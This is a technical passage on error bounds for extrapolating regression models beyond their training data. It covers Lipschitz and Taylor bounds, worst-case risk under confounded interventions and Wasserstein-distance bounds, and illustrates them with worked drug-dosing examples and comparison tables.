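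Real records may also contain mistakes. *Robustly Reliable Learning for Regression* allows for these by requiring a function to fit all but $b$ of the records. The possible predictions are then the union of the envelopes left after deleting each set of up to $b$ records, excluding any deletion that leaves two records violating the Lipschitz bound between them. For three records from the clinic, with responses 8, 9 and 10 at doses 0.8, 0.9 and 1, the envelope at dose 1.5 runs from 5 to 15 when $K = 10$. If any one record may be wrong, the lower limit drops to $9 - 6 = 3$, because the last record might be the one deleted. The upper limit stays at 15, because each of the other records also implies it.

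All these limits depend on $K$, so an analyst who estimates $K$ from the same records no longer has a strict guarantee.

### From prediction error to worst-case risk

The lemma bounds the error at each dose. For sets of interventions that include at least one confounding-removing intervention, Proposition 4.5 in Christiansen and colleagues turns this into a bound on the worst-case risk. The true function is then a minimax solution with risk $\mathrm{Var}(\xi)$, so we only need to bound how much larger the worst-case risk of $\hat f$ can be.

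Write $D = f(X) - \hat f(X)$ for the part of the error that comes from using the wrong function. By the earlier split of the risk into three terms, under any intervention $i$

$$\mathbb{E}_i[(Y-\hat f(X))^2] - \mathrm{Var}(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_i[D^2] + 2\,\mathbb{E}_i[\xi D].$$

By the lemma $|D|$ is at most $2K\delta$, so the first term is at most $4\delta^2K^2$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the cross term to $2 \cdot \mathrm{sd}(\xi) \cdot 2K\delta$, where $\mathrm{sd}(\xi)$ is the standard deviation of the noise term. Together they give Proposition 4.5: the worst-case risk of $\hat f$ exceeds the best possible by at most

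$$4\delta^2K^2 + 4\delta K\,\mathrm{sd}(\xi).$$

If *every* intervention in the set removes the confounding, the cross term is zero and only $4\delta^2K^2$ remains, because ξ has mean zero and is independent of $X$, and therefore of $D$.

This is approximate generalisation in the sense defined earlier. Given $K$ and δ, the analyst can work out the size of the gap, because she knows the distribution of ξ from the training records.

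For $K = 1$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\mathrm{sd}(\xi) = 0.5$, the bound is $0.04 + 0.20 = 0.24$, or 0.04 if every intervention removes the confounding. Since the noise variance is 0.25, the worst-case risk may almost double in the first case and rises by at most 16% in the second. Proposition 4.5 is equivalent to bounding the root mean squared error by $\mathrm{sd}(\xi) + 2K\delta$, which is 0.7 here, compared with 0.5 for the true function.

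A small example shows that both figures are realistic worst cases. A study covers doses from 1 to 2 units, where the drug has no effect. Half the patients have ξ = 0.5 and the other half have ξ = −0.5. Outside this range, the true function has slope 1, so it equals −0.1 at 0.9 and 0.1 at 2.1. The learned function has slope −1 there, so it equals 0.1 at 0.9 and −0.1 at 2.1. Its prediction is therefore 0.2 too high at 0.9 and 0.2 too low at 2.1.

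In one intervention, a lottery gives each patient 0.9 or 2.1 units with equal probability. The error is then ±0.2 from the wrong function plus ±0.5 from the noise, with independent signs. Its mean square is $0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29$, which is 0.04 above the noise variance. In a second intervention, doctors give 2.1 units to every patient with ξ = 0.5 and 0.9 units to everyone else. The two parts of the error now always have the same sign, so every patient's error is 0.7 in absolute value and the risk is 0.49, which is 0.24 above the noise variance. The functions must have rounded corners at doses 1 and 2 to be differentiable, which lowers these figures by an arbitrarily small amount. Neither bound can be improved for an arbitrary $\hat f$ in the class.

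Choosing the midpoint of the envelope as $\hat f$ helps, because the midpoint is never more than $K\delta$ from the truth, half of what the lemma allows. Replacing $2K\delta$ with $K\delta$ gives a bound of $\delta^2K^2 + 2\delta K\,\mathrm{sd}(\xi)$, which is 0.11 with the numbers above, or 0.01 without the cross term. In the example, the midpoint rule predicts zero at both outside doses, and sorting the patients then produces errors of 0.6 and a risk of 0.36.

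### How the gap grows with distance

Christiansen and colleagues comment that the gap in Proposition 4.5 "grows with the square of δ", and Jakobsen repeats the remark in his thesis. This is accurate if every intervention removes the confounding. Otherwise it is misleading for small shifts, because the cross term is linear in δ and exceeds the quadratic term whenever $K\delta < \mathrm{sd}(\xi)$. At $\delta = 0.1$, the linear term accounts for 0.20 of the bound's 0.24. Halving δ to 0.05 reduces the bound to 0.11, a little under half, whereas quadratic growth would reduce it to a quarter. At $\delta = 0.01$, the linear term makes up 98% of the bound.

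The distinction matters most when planning a modest extension of a study. With a purely quadratic bound, small steps outside the data would add almost no error. If the doses may still depend on the hidden causes, a small step raises the error bound roughly in proportion to its length.

In the clinic example, with $K = 10$, $\mathrm{sd}(\xi) = 0.5$ and a dose of 1.5 units, the bound $4\delta^2K^2$ is 100, or 400 times the noise variance, even if doctors assign the dose at random. The bound stays below the noise variance only for doses up to $1 + 0.5/(2 \times 10) = 1.025$ units. If the set also contains interventions that leave some confounding in place, that limit falls to about 1.010. A bound on the first derivative is useful when $K\delta$ is small compared with the noise. If the function is steep in the study, $K$ must be large, so $\delta$ has to be small.

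### When every intervention preserves the confounding

If no intervention in the set removes the confounding, another function may have a lower worst-case risk than $f$, and the lowest possible worst-case risk may depend on the unknown part of $f$. Both the analyst's prediction and the risk it is compared against are then uncertain.

Proposition 4.6 covers this case. Take a model M with true function $f$ that fits the training data, and let $f^*$ be a function in the gradient-bounded class whose worst-case risk in M is within ε of the best possible. Then in any other model $\tilde M$ with the same training distribution, the worst-case risk of $f^*$ exceeds the best possible by at most

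$$\varepsilon + 12\delta^2K^2 + 32\,\delta K\,\mathrm{sd}(\xi) + 4\sqrt2\,\delta K\sqrt\varepsilon.$$

Christiansen and colleagues call $M$ the true model, but the argument still works if $M$ and $\tilde M$ are swapped. The analyst can therefore pick any extension of $f$ that obeys the bound, find a near-minimax function for that extension, and apply the result with the real world as $\tilde M$.

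The proof starts from the fact that a confounding-preserving intervention produces the same joint distribution of $X$ and ξ in both models. The models differ only in their true functions, $f$ and $\tilde f$, which agree on the support and so differ by at most $2K\delta$ outside it. Now let $D = \tilde f(X) - f(X)$. Expanding the square shows that, for any candidate $g$, the risk in $\tilde M$ equals the risk in M plus three extra terms:

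$$\mathbb{E}_i[D^2] \;+\; 2\,\mathbb{E}_i[D\,(f(X)-g(X))] \;+\; 2\,\mathbb{E}_i[\xi D].$$

The squared term lies between 0 and $4\delta^2K^2$. The term with $\xi$ is the cross term from Proposition 4.5, which is at most $4\delta K\,\mathrm{sd}(\xi)$ in absolute value. The middle term is new and depends on how far $g$ is from $f$. It could be very large for an arbitrary $g$. But if the worst-case risk of $g$ is no higher than that of the true function, the two functions differ by at most $2\,\mathrm{sd}(\xi)$ in root mean square, by the earlier limit of $4\,\mathrm{Var}(\xi)$ on their mean squared difference. The middle term is then at most $2 \cdot 2\delta K \cdot 2\,\mathrm{sd}(\xi) = 8\delta K\,\mathrm{sd}(\xi)$.

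The proof applies this expansion once to the best possible risk in $\tilde M$ and once to $f^*$. The best possible risk in $\tilde M$ is at most $8\delta^2K^2 + 12\delta K\,\mathrm{sd}(\xi)$ lower than in M. The $8\delta^2K^2$ term arises because good functions in $\tilde M$ are close to $\tilde f$, but the middle term involves their distance from $f$, and converting one distance into the other adds $2\,\mathbb{E}_i[D^2]$.

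The risk of $f^*$ is higher in $\tilde M$ than in $M$ by at most $4\delta^2K^2 + 20\delta K\,\mathrm{sd}(\xi) + 4\sqrt2\,\delta K\sqrt\varepsilon$. Of the 20, the cross term contributes 4 and the middle term 8. The remaining 8 and the term with $\sqrt\varepsilon$ come from an extra step in the proof. A function that is only nearly minimax might do slightly worse than $f$, in which case the $2\,\mathrm{sd}(\xi)$ result does not apply to it, so the proof compares it with an auxiliary function that does at least as well as $f$. Adding the two limits gives the 12 and the 32.

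For $K = 1$, $\delta = 0.1$, $\mathrm{sd}(\xi) = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, the bound is $0.12 + 1.60 = 1.72$, nearly seven times the noise variance. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it would be about 1.79. This bound is very loose. In $M$, the root mean squared error of an exact minimax solution is at most $\mathrm{sd}(\xi) = 0.5$, because the true function achieves that. Changing $f$ to $\tilde f$ adds at most $2K\delta = 0.2$ to this error. The total risk of $f^*$ in $\tilde M$ is therefore at most $0.7^2 = 0.49$, so its excess over the best possible risk is also at most 0.49.

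Working with root mean squared errors throughout does better still. Let $r$ be the smallest worst-case root mean squared error in M. Replacing $f$ by $\tilde f$ changes the root mean squared error of every candidate by at most $2K\delta$, under every intervention. So in $\tilde M$ the minimax solution $f^*$ has a worst-case value of at most $r + 2K\delta$, and no candidate has one below $r - 2K\delta$. The excess risk is then at most

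$$(r+2K\delta)^2 - (r-2K\delta)^2 = 8\delta K r \le 8\delta K\,\mathrm{sd}(\xi),$$

which is 0.40. The calculation assumes that $r \ge 2K\delta$. If $r$ is smaller, the entire risk of $f^*$ is below $(4K\delta)^2$, and that is no larger than $8\delta K\,\mathrm{sd}(\xi)$ as long as $\mathrm{sd}(\xi) \ge 2K\delta$. For larger shifts, $(\mathrm{sd}(\xi) + 2K\delta)^2$ serves as the limit.

The published proof loses a factor of four mainly by treating the three extra terms separately. For example, it uses the highest value of $2\,\mathbb{E}_i[\xi D]$ for $f^*$ and the lowest for the competitors, although under any one intervention the term is the same for $f^*$ and the competitors. When ε = 0, the proof doesn't need the auxiliary function.

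The lottery between 0.9 and 2.1 units ignores everything about the patient, so it counts as both a confounding-preserving and a confounding-removing intervention. Sorting the patients is also confounding-preserving, provided that severity affects the dose only through $h_2(H, N_X)$ and can be determined from that term. With these two interventions the gap again comes arbitrarily close to 0.24, so the smallest valid bound for these numbers must lie between 0.24 and 0.40.

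The table gives the bounds at several distances, with $K = 1$ and $\mathrm{sd}(\xi) = 0.5$.

| δ | 4δ²K² only | Proposition 4.5 | Proposition 4.6, ε = 0 | Root-mean-square argument, ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.0204 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 1.72 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 11.00 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 28.00 | 6.25 |

The constants 12 and 32 are therefore a poor measure of how hard the confounding-preserving case is. A more careful proof gives a bound for this case that is less than twice the one in Proposition 4.5 at small distances and almost equal to it at large ones.

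### Both functions have to obey the bound

Christiansen and colleagues state Proposition 4.5 for every function $f^*$ that equals $f$ on the support, and Jakobsen reprints it in the same form. Taken literally, the proposition is false. For example, a function that equals $10x$ up to dose 1 and then rises to 1,000 at dose 1.5 also equals $f$ on the support, but its risk at dose 1.5 far exceeds the bound. The proof in the appendix takes $f^*$ from the gradient-bounded class, which is necessary because the lemma uses the bound on both functions. Proposition 4.6 states this condition explicitly.

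The omitted condition is easy to add, but a fitted model may not satisfy it. Fitting a flexible model to the records makes it agree with $f$ where there are data, but does not limit the model's slope elsewhere. The analyst has to impose that limit or check it.

The two functions need not share the same constant. Let $L_f$ and $L_{\hat f}$ be their Lipschitz constants, and let η be the largest difference between them on the support, to allow for an imperfect fit. Going from $x$ to the nearest support point $z$ and back gives

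$$|f(x) - \hat f(x)| \le |f(x)-f(z)| + |f(z)-\hat f(z)| + |\hat f(z)-\hat f(x)| \le (L_f + L_{\hat f})\,\delta + \eta.$$

With $L_f = L_{\hat f} = K$ and a perfect fit, this bound reduces to the lemma. Here η is the largest error on the support, not the average error. A model with a small average error can still have a large error at the edge of the support, where extrapolation starts.

In the general form, the analyst has to assume $L_f$ but controls the second constant, the bound on the model's slope. Suppose $L_f = 10$ in the clinic and the fitted curve has a slope of up to 200 just past dose 1. At 1.5 units the error may then be as large as $(10 + 200) \times 0.5 = 105$. If she flattens the curve beyond dose 1, the second constant is zero on that stretch, which is the only place where the derivation uses it. The limit falls to 5, the same as under the midpoint rule. No change to the model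 can lower it further, because the remaining 5 points come from $L_f$. If the drug's true effect changes at up to 50 points per unit beyond the study, the error can reach 25 however smooth the model is.

Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025), in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, give a version for finite samples. They assume that both functions have the same known Lipschitz constant $L$ and that the noise in each reading is at most $\varepsilon_{\max}$ in absolute value. The error at $x$ is then at most

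$$2L\,\|x - x_{\text{near}}\| + \varepsilon_{\max},$$

where $x_{\text{near}}$ is the nearest training input. This form suits a model that passes exactly through the noisy reading at $x_{\text{near}}$. If the model misses the reading by some amount, that amount has to go on top. Ataei and colleagues call this bound trivial and use it as a baseline for tighter ones, but it has the advantage that the analyst can compute the distance from her own records, without knowing the support.

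Ataei and colleagues also contrast bounds of this type with those from network verification methods such as CROWN, which calculate how much a trained network's output can change when its input changes. Verification bounds constrain $\hat f$ but not $f$, so a network with a certified Lipschitz constant of 1 could still be wrong by any amount outside the data.

The distance δ is a cautious choice because it is the distance to the support from the farthest test input, which means one patient far outside the study determines the bound for everybody. But the lemma holds separately at each input, so when every intervention removes the confounding, we can replace $4\delta^2K^2$ with $4K^2$ times the mean squared distance to the support, using the intervention with the largest mean. If one patient in twenty receives 1.5 units and the rest stay within the tested range, this lowers the clinic's bound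 from 100 to 5. Other bounds average over the whole shift using the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. *Into the danger zone* (2026) warns that these bounds are meaningful only for small shifts.

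## What changes when shift is measured between distributions?

Unlike the distance δ, the Wasserstein distance between the training and test distributions depends on how many test inputs lie far from the training support and on how the training inputs are spread over it. It leads to a bound on the average error over the test population. This bound requires only that the average training error be small.

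### The Wasserstein-1 bound

A transport plan describes how to reshape the training distribution into the test distribution, as if it were a pile of sand, by specifying how much to move from each place to each other place. Formally, a plan is a joint distribution for a pair $(X, X')$, where $X$ follows the training distribution and $X'$ the test distribution. The average distance moved is $\mathbb{E}\|X - X'\|$, and the *Wasserstein-1 distance* $W_1$ is the smallest value of this average over all plans.

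Let $g(x) = |f(x) - \hat f(x)|$ be the size of the error at $x$. By the triangle inequality, $g$ changes no faster than the two functions combined:

$$|g(x') - g(x)| \le |f(x') - f(x)| + |\hat f(x') - \hat f(x)| \le (L_f + L_{\hat f})\,\|x' - x\|.$$

Averaging over the pairs in any transport plan gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,g(X') - \mathbb{E}\,g(X) \le (L_f + L_{\hat f})\;\mathbb{E}\|X' - X\|.$$

The left-hand side is the same for every plan, so we can use the cheapest one on the right:

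$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}|f(X) - \hat f(X)| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}|f(X) - \hat f(X)| + (L_f + L_{\hat f})\,W_1.$$

Guerra, Nelsen and Yang (2025) prove a version of this in which the inputs and outputs can be functions (*Learning Where to Learn*, Proposition 3.1). Their last step uses Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, which states that $W_1$ equals the largest difference between the training average and the test average that any function with Lipschitz constant 1 can have. The argument above needs only the easy half, that no such function has a larger difference than $W_1$. The other half shows that we cannot replace $W_1$ with anything smaller if all we know about $g$ is its Lipschitz constant. But if the model is exact on the support, we also know that $g$ is zero there.

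### Movement inside the support

Suppose the training doses are uniform between 0 and 1 and the test doses are uniform between 0 and 1.2. The model and the true function both satisfy the derivative bound with $K = 1$, and they agree on the training support. One optimal transport plan multiplies every training dose by 1.2. It moves a dose $x$ by $0.2x$, which averages 0.1, so the Wasserstein bound on the mean absolute error is $2 \times 0.1 = 0.2$.

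The 2Kδ lemma gives a bound of 0.4 for the farthest dose, but only one test dose in six is above 1, and those doses exceed 1 by 0.1 on average. The bound averaged over all the test doses is therefore $2 \times \tfrac16 \times 0.1 \approx 0.033$, a sixth of the Wasserstein bound.

A different plan, which moves the sand the same distance on average, shows where the factor of six comes from. It leaves five sixths of the sand in place and moves the remaining sixth, taken evenly from the range between 0 and 1, to the range between 1 and 1.2. That sixth travels from an average dose of 0.5 to one of 1.1, a distance of 0.6. The Wasserstein bound counts the full 0.6, but only the last 0.1 can add error, because the first 0.5 lies inside the support, where the model makes no errors.

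When the model is exact on the support, the averaged pointwise bound is never worse than the Wasserstein bound, because every transport plan must reach each test input from points in the support, and these are at least as far away as the nearest support point. The two bounds can differ widely. If every test patient receives 0.5 units, the model makes no errors, but $W_1$ is 0.25 and the Wasserstein bound is 0.5.

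### Imperfect models and unbounded supports

A fitted model is rarely exact, and when it isn't, the Wasserstein bound can instead be the tighter of the two. This is because the pointwise bound includes η, the largest error anywhere on the support, while the Wasserstein bound includes only the average error.

Suppose again that the training doses are uniform between 0 and 1 and that $K = 1$. The model is wrong by 0.1 at dose 0.5, and its error falls linearly to zero at 0.45 and 0.55, so the average error is 0.005. Now every doctor prescribes 0.01 units more. The Wasserstein bound is $0.005 + 2 \times 0.01 = 0.025$, but the pointwise bound is slightly over 0.1 because of the error near dose 0.5. The average is also easier to check. If there is no hidden confounding and the analyst knows the noise variance, she can estimate the average squared error from held-out records, but she can't determine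 the largest error from any finite set of records without further assumptions.

The Wasserstein form is also better when the support is unbounded. If the training inputs follow a normal distribution and the test inputs follow the same distribution shifted up by one standard deviation, δ is zero, even though the analyst has few or no readings in the tails. The Wasserstein bound does reflect the shift, adding $2K$ times one standard deviation to the training error. Rare inputs cause a similar problem for δ. If one patient in ten thousand received 1.5 units, that dose belongs to the support, so δ is zero even for a population in which everybody receives it. Adding that one patient to the training data hardly changes $W_1$.

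The Wasserstein bound never falls below $(L_f + L_{\hat f})W_1$, however accurate the model becomes on the training distribution, but actual test errors can keep falling. *Into the danger zone* reports this for two networks, one trained on a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and the other trained to solve the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. In both cases, the test error kept falling as the number of training samples grew, though more slowly than the error on the training distribution, while the Wasserstein distance stayed large. The paper's explanation assumes much more about $f$ than a Lipschitz constant. Its criticism of Wasserstein bounds is especially relevant to problems with many inputs, since the distance can grow with the number of inputs.

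### Squared errors

For mean squared error, Guerra and colleagues use the Wasserstein-2 distance $W_2$, the square root of the least average *squared* distance moved. Write $C = L_f + L_{\hat f}$, and let $m$ and $m'$ be the second moments of the training and test inputs, meaning the averages of $\|X\|^2$. Their bound is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[(f - \hat f)^2] \le \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[(f - \hat f)^2] + C\sqrt{4C^2(m + m') + 16\big(f(0)^2 + \hat f(0)^2\big)}\;W_2.$$

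The proof factorises the difference between two squared errors as $g(x')^2 - g(x)^2 = (g(x') + g(x))(g(x') - g(x))$. The second factor is at most $C\|x' - x\|$, as before. The first factor, the sum of the two errors, can grow without limit when the inputs are unbounded, so the proof bounds it using the inputs' distance from zero and the size of the functions at zero. Since squared error can grow with the square of the distance from zero, a bound that is linear in $W_2$ needs a multiplier that depends on how widely the inputs are spread.

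This version is very loose in the dosing example, where $W_2 = 0.2/\sqrt3 \approx 0.115$ and the second moments are 0.333 and 0.48. If we take both functions to be zero at dose 0, the bound on the mean squared error is 0.83. Adding 100 to both functions leaves the errors unchanged but raises the bound to about 131, because the proof limits the difference between the functions by the sum of their sizes.

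We can avoid the second moments by working with root mean squared errors. For each pair in a transport plan, $g(X') \le g(X) + C\|X' - X\|$. The triangle inequality for root mean squares then gives

$$\mathrm{RMS}_{\text{test}} \le \mathrm{RMS}_{\text{train}} + C\,W_2.$$

In the example, this bound limits the root mean squared error to 0.23 and the mean squared error to 0.053. It is always at least as tight as the published bound if the model is exact on the training distribution, but the published bound can be tighter when the training error is large.

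| Bound for the dosing example | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Farthest test dose | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Wasserstein, Guerra and colleagues | 0.2 | 0.83 |
| Wasserstein, root-mean-square form | – | 0.053 |
| Pointwise bound, averaged over test doses | 0.033 | 0.0089 |

### Distributionally robust regression

The bounds above apply to a model that is already fitted. *Distributionally robust regression* uses the Wasserstein distance to choose the model. The analyst picks a radius ρ and looks for the function with the smallest worst-case risk over all distributions within distance ρ of the training distribution. These are distributions of the pair $(X, Y)$, so both the doses and the relation between dose and response may change.

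This sounds hard to compute, because the set contains infinitely many distributions. A result in Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression*, makes it simpler. Let ℓ be a loss function, such as the absolute value of the prediction error, and let Λ be the Lipschitz constant of $\ell(\hat f(x) - y)$ as a function of $x$ and $y$ together. If Λ is finite, Lemma 2.3 states that

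$$\sup_{W_1(Q, P) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\hat f(X) - Y)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\hat f(X) - Y)] + \rho\Lambda,$$

where $P$ is the training distribution. The two sides are equal under either of two conditions. The inequality follows from the same averaging over transport plans as before. For equality, some distribution has to raise the risk by the full amount ρΛ.

In the clinic, suppose $\hat f(x) = 10x$ with absolute loss and no limit on dose or response. Liu and colleagues measure distance by the largest change in any coordinate, so raising the dose by one unit and lowering the response by one point is a move of length 1. This move can add 11 to the loss, so Λ = 11. With ρ = 0.1, the worst-case risk should be 1.1 above the ordinary risk. We can construct a distribution that reaches it by choosing 1% of the patients from those who responded no better than predicted, raising their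 doses by 10 units and lowering their responses by 10 points. The average distance moved across all patients is 0.1. Each chosen patient's loss rises by 110, so the mean loss rises by exactly 1.1.

The first of the two conditions for equality describes this kind of case, where the loss keeps growing at its steepest rate arbitrarily far away. The second, for bounded data, requires a point $z_0$ around which every small neighbourhood has positive probability, and from which the loss rises at the steepest rate over at least some fixed distance. Here we should read the equality as applying to small radii. No two distributions on a bounded set are farther apart than the set's diameter, so increasing ρ beyond that adds no new distributions and cannot raise the worst-case risk.

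If the model is steep only over a short stretch, the penalty can be much larger than the actual increase in risk. Suppose $\hat f$ rises with slope 200 over a dose range of 0.01 and is flat everywhere else. Then Λ = 201, and ρ = 0.1 gives a penalty of 20.1. But changing the dose cannot change the prediction by more than 2 points, so the actual increase in risk is at most 2.1.

With absolute loss, Λ is at most $L_{\hat f} + 1$, so adding ρΛ to the ordinary risk penalises the model's steepest slope and produces a flatter function. The effect depends on which Wasserstein distance defines the set. Liu and colleagues show that for $W_2$ and small radii, the added term is approximately ρ times the root mean square of the loss gradient over the training distribution, provided the gradient does not change too abruptly. Moving a few patients very far increases $W_2$ sharply, so the typical slope matters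 more than the steepest one. This is a disadvantage for extrapolation, because an average over the training distribution barely restricts the slope outside the data, whereas the $W_1$ penalty uses the Lipschitz constant on the whole domain.

When the data are unbounded, limiting $W_1$ does not limit the increase in mean squared loss. If we move a fraction $m$ of the patients a distance $\rho/m$, the average distance moved is $\rho$, but the mean squared loss rises by roughly $m(\rho/m)^2 = \rho^2/m$, which grows without bound as $m$ shrinks. The paper therefore uses $W_2$ or a higher order for squared loss.

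Allowing the relation between X and Y to change makes the guarantee more general but looser. Suppose only the doses shift, by a $W_1$ distance of $w$, while $f$ and the independent noise stay the same. Each response then changes by up to $L_f$ times the change in dose, so the pair $(X, Y)$ may move by up to $\max(1, L_f)\,w$, and ρ has to be at least that large to be safe. With $L_f = L_{\hat f} = 10$ and absolute loss, the penalty is up to $10w \times 11 = 110w$, whereas the bound for a fixed $f$ adds only $20w$. An analyst who is confident that the drug works the same way in the new population has little reason to use the looser bound.

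### Rates and experiments

Liu and colleagues also calculate how much data this method needs. They assume that $f$ has smoothness α in $d$ inputs, where α = 1 means roughly that $f$ has a bounded Lipschitz constant and larger values mean that higher derivatives are bounded too. The estimator is a neural network whose Lipschitz constant is at most a limit that grows with the sample size $n$. For losses with a finite Lipschitz constant, they bound the expected excess of the network's worst-case risk over the best possible by a constant times

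$$n^{-\alpha/(2d+3\alpha)} + \rho\, n^{(d+1)/(2d+3\alpha)},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. For squared loss the first term improves to $n^{-2\alpha/(2d+5\alpha)}$. The same paper shows that a small excess carries over to ordinary risk. Under any single distribution within the radius, the excess ordinary risk is at most the excess worst-case risk plus 4ρ times the Lipschitz constant of ℓ.

With one input and α = 1, the first term is $n^{-1/5}$, so halving it takes 32 times as many records. For squared loss, it takes about 11 times as many. Ordinary regression without a robustness requirement can achieve $n^{-2/3}$, so three times as many records are enough. These are upper bounds, and the paper leaves open whether another method could improve on them.

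The second term is more troubling because, for a fixed radius, it grows with $n$, so the guarantee gets worse as data accumulate. It grows because the proof allows the network to become steeper with more data to approximate $f$ more closely, and a steeper network is more sensitive to shifts. To keep the first rate with one input and α = 1, the radius has to shrink at least as fast as $n^{-3/5}$. The rates therefore describe protection against shifts that vanish as the sample grows, not against a fixed shift, such as a clinic's next population taking half a unit more.

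Liu and colleagues ran simulations with ten inputs and 1,000 training records. They replaced up to 25% of the records with records from a different model, in which both the inputs and the regression function had changed. They then tested on clean data and on data with twice the training share of replacements. They capped the network's Lipschitz constant at 10, chose the radius by cross-validation, and repeated each experiment 20 times. With squared loss and a quarter of the training records replaced, the robust method's error on the contaminated test data was 1.377, about 11% lower than the 1.555 from ordinary fitting.

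But the improvement was about as large without any replacements. On clean training and test data, the robust method had an error of 0.973 and ordinary fitting 1.088. In a classification version of the experiment, where the replacements had reversed labels, the robust method's advantage on the clean test set was largest without contamination (86.8% accuracy against 77.2%) and smallest when 25% of the labels were wrong (83.0% against 81.3%). This suggests that much of the benefit came from a smoother model, which helps with a small, noisy sample whether or not the distribution shifts.

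On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the gains were mostly below one percentage point. The training set had 3,000 images, some of which were masked, marked in a corner or covered in noise, and some labels were changed to similar-looking digits. With the heaviest pixel noise, ordinary fitting scored slightly higher on the perturbed test images (78.1% against 77.8%).

The regression simulation also does not test extrapolation, because Liu and colleagues clipped the shifted continuous inputs to between 0 and 1, which kept every perturbed input inside the original support. The results are evidence that the method copes with contaminated records and a changed relation, but they provide no information about doses beyond the study.

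### Choosing where to collect data

An analyst who can choose where to collect data can also use the Wasserstein bound to guide that choice. The bound's two terms are the training error and a penalty for the distance between the training and test distributions, and both depend on the training distribution. Guerra and colleagues consider several possible test distributions and look for a training distribution that makes the average squared error across them small.

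Their alternating algorithm fits a model to data from the current training distribution, adjusts the distribution to reduce the sum of the two terms in the bound, and repeats. Neither step can increase the bound, but the error may not fall even when the bound does. The bound also contains unknown Lipschitz constants. In one experiment, Guerra and colleagues estimated them as the largest ratio of output change to input change over a sample of input pairs. This method can underestimate the constants but cannot overestimate them, so the result is only a guide for choosing data.

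A second algorithm does not use the bound. It adjusts the training distribution by gradient descent to reduce the average test error, refitting the model at each step. So far it works only for kernel regression and similar linear methods.

Guerra and colleagues first show how much the choice can matter with an example from electrical impedance tomography, which reconstructs the conductivity inside a body from voltages and currents at its surface. They trained four networks, each on voltage patterns from a narrow band of frequencies, and tested all four on frequencies from 0.5π to 7π. The table gives the average relative error of the reconstruction and, in the last column, the Wasserstein-1 distance between the training and test frequencies.

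| Training frequencies | Error on the training distribution | Error on the test distribution | $W_1$ between frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5π to π | 0.034 | 0.796 | 3.0π |
| 3.5π to 4π | 0.081 | 0.078 | 1.5π |
| 5π to 5.5π | 0.021 | 0.066 | 1.9π |
| 6.5π to 7π | 0.017 | 0.132 | 3.0π |

The two bands in the middle of the range have the smallest distances and the smallest test errors. The band from 5π to 5.5π does slightly better than the closest band, possibly because its training error is much lower. But the lowest and highest bands are equally far from the test distribution, and their test errors differ by a factor of six. The distance between frequencies is only a rough substitute for the distance between voltage patterns that the bound uses. Any bound of this form also gives only an upper limit, so the actual error can be anywhere below it.

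Guerra and colleagues tested the gradient method on four standard benchmark functions and ten Gaussian test distributions with random means and covariances. The training distribution was also Gaussian, with an adjustable covariance. On the five-input Friedman-1 benchmark, optimising the covariance reduced the relative error from 0.754 to 0.144, with 16,384 training samples in both cases. An error of 1 corresponds to always predicting zero. On the Ishigami function, the error was still 0.872 after optimisation. The gains were also smaller once the team counted the function evaluations used in the search.

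They applied the alternating algorithm to two problems in which a network learns to solve a differential equation. In the first, the network predicts voltages at the boundary of a region from the currents there. They drew 64 test distributions and adjusted a single frequency, and both the bound and the test error fell over ten rounds. In the second, the network predicts fluid pressure in a porous material from the material's conductivity. With 20 test distributions and one adjustable parameter, the test error settled at about 4%. By the definition they give for the first problem, this is a ratio of squared errors, so it corresponds to a root mean squared error of about 20%.

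Averaging the error over several test distributions is the same as averaging it over their mixture, as Guerra and colleagues point out. An analyst with unlimited data and a free choice of training distribution can therefore minimise this average error by fitting the model to data from the mixture. Designing a training distribution becomes useful when samples are limited or the analyst can only choose among certain distributions, such as single Gaussians. The reported gains are relative to the starting distribution, so they do not show how the designed distributions would compare with the mixture.

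Both algorithms also need the true response at any input the analyst chooses. A numerical solver can provide this for a differential equation, but a clinic that is not allowed to prescribe more than one unit cannot collect responses at 1.5 units.

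## What is gained by bounding higher derivatives?

A bound on the second derivative lets the analyst extrapolate from both the value and the slope of the response at the edge of the data. Close to the data, this gives a much smaller error bound than a bound on the gradient does, but farther away the error bound can be larger. If the data are imperfect, estimating the slope also adds error.

### The Taylor bound

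For a unit vector $v$, the *q-th directional derivative* of a function is its $q$-th derivative along the straight line in direction $v$. Suppose that $f$ and $\hat f$ agree on the support and that all their $q$-th directional derivatives are continuous and stay between $-M$ and $M$. Let $z$ be the support point nearest to the test input $x$, and suppose that the support contains small balls arbitrarily close to $z$. Since $f$ and $\hat f$ agree throughout these balls, they have the same derivatives there, and by continuity their derivatives up to order $q-1$ also agree at $z$.

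Now let $v$ point from $z$ to $x$ and follow the difference between the functions along that line, $\varphi(t) = f(z+tv) - \hat f(z+tv)$. At $t = 0$, the function φ and its first $q-1$ derivatives are zero, so every term of its Taylor expansion vanishes except the remainder. For some $t^*$ between 0 and $\|x-z\|$,

$$|f(x) - \hat f(x)| = |\varphi^{(q)}(t^*)|\,\frac{\|x-z\|^q}{q!} \;\le\; \frac{2M\delta^q}{q!}.$$

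With $q = 1$ and $M = K$, this is the earlier limit of $2K\delta$. As before, the line from $z$ to $x$ must lie in a region where the bound holds. The limit cannot be tightened, because two functions that are zero on the support can equal $Mt^q/q!$ and $-Mt^q/q!$ at distance $t$ outside it, apart from an arbitrarily small amount of smoothing at the edge.

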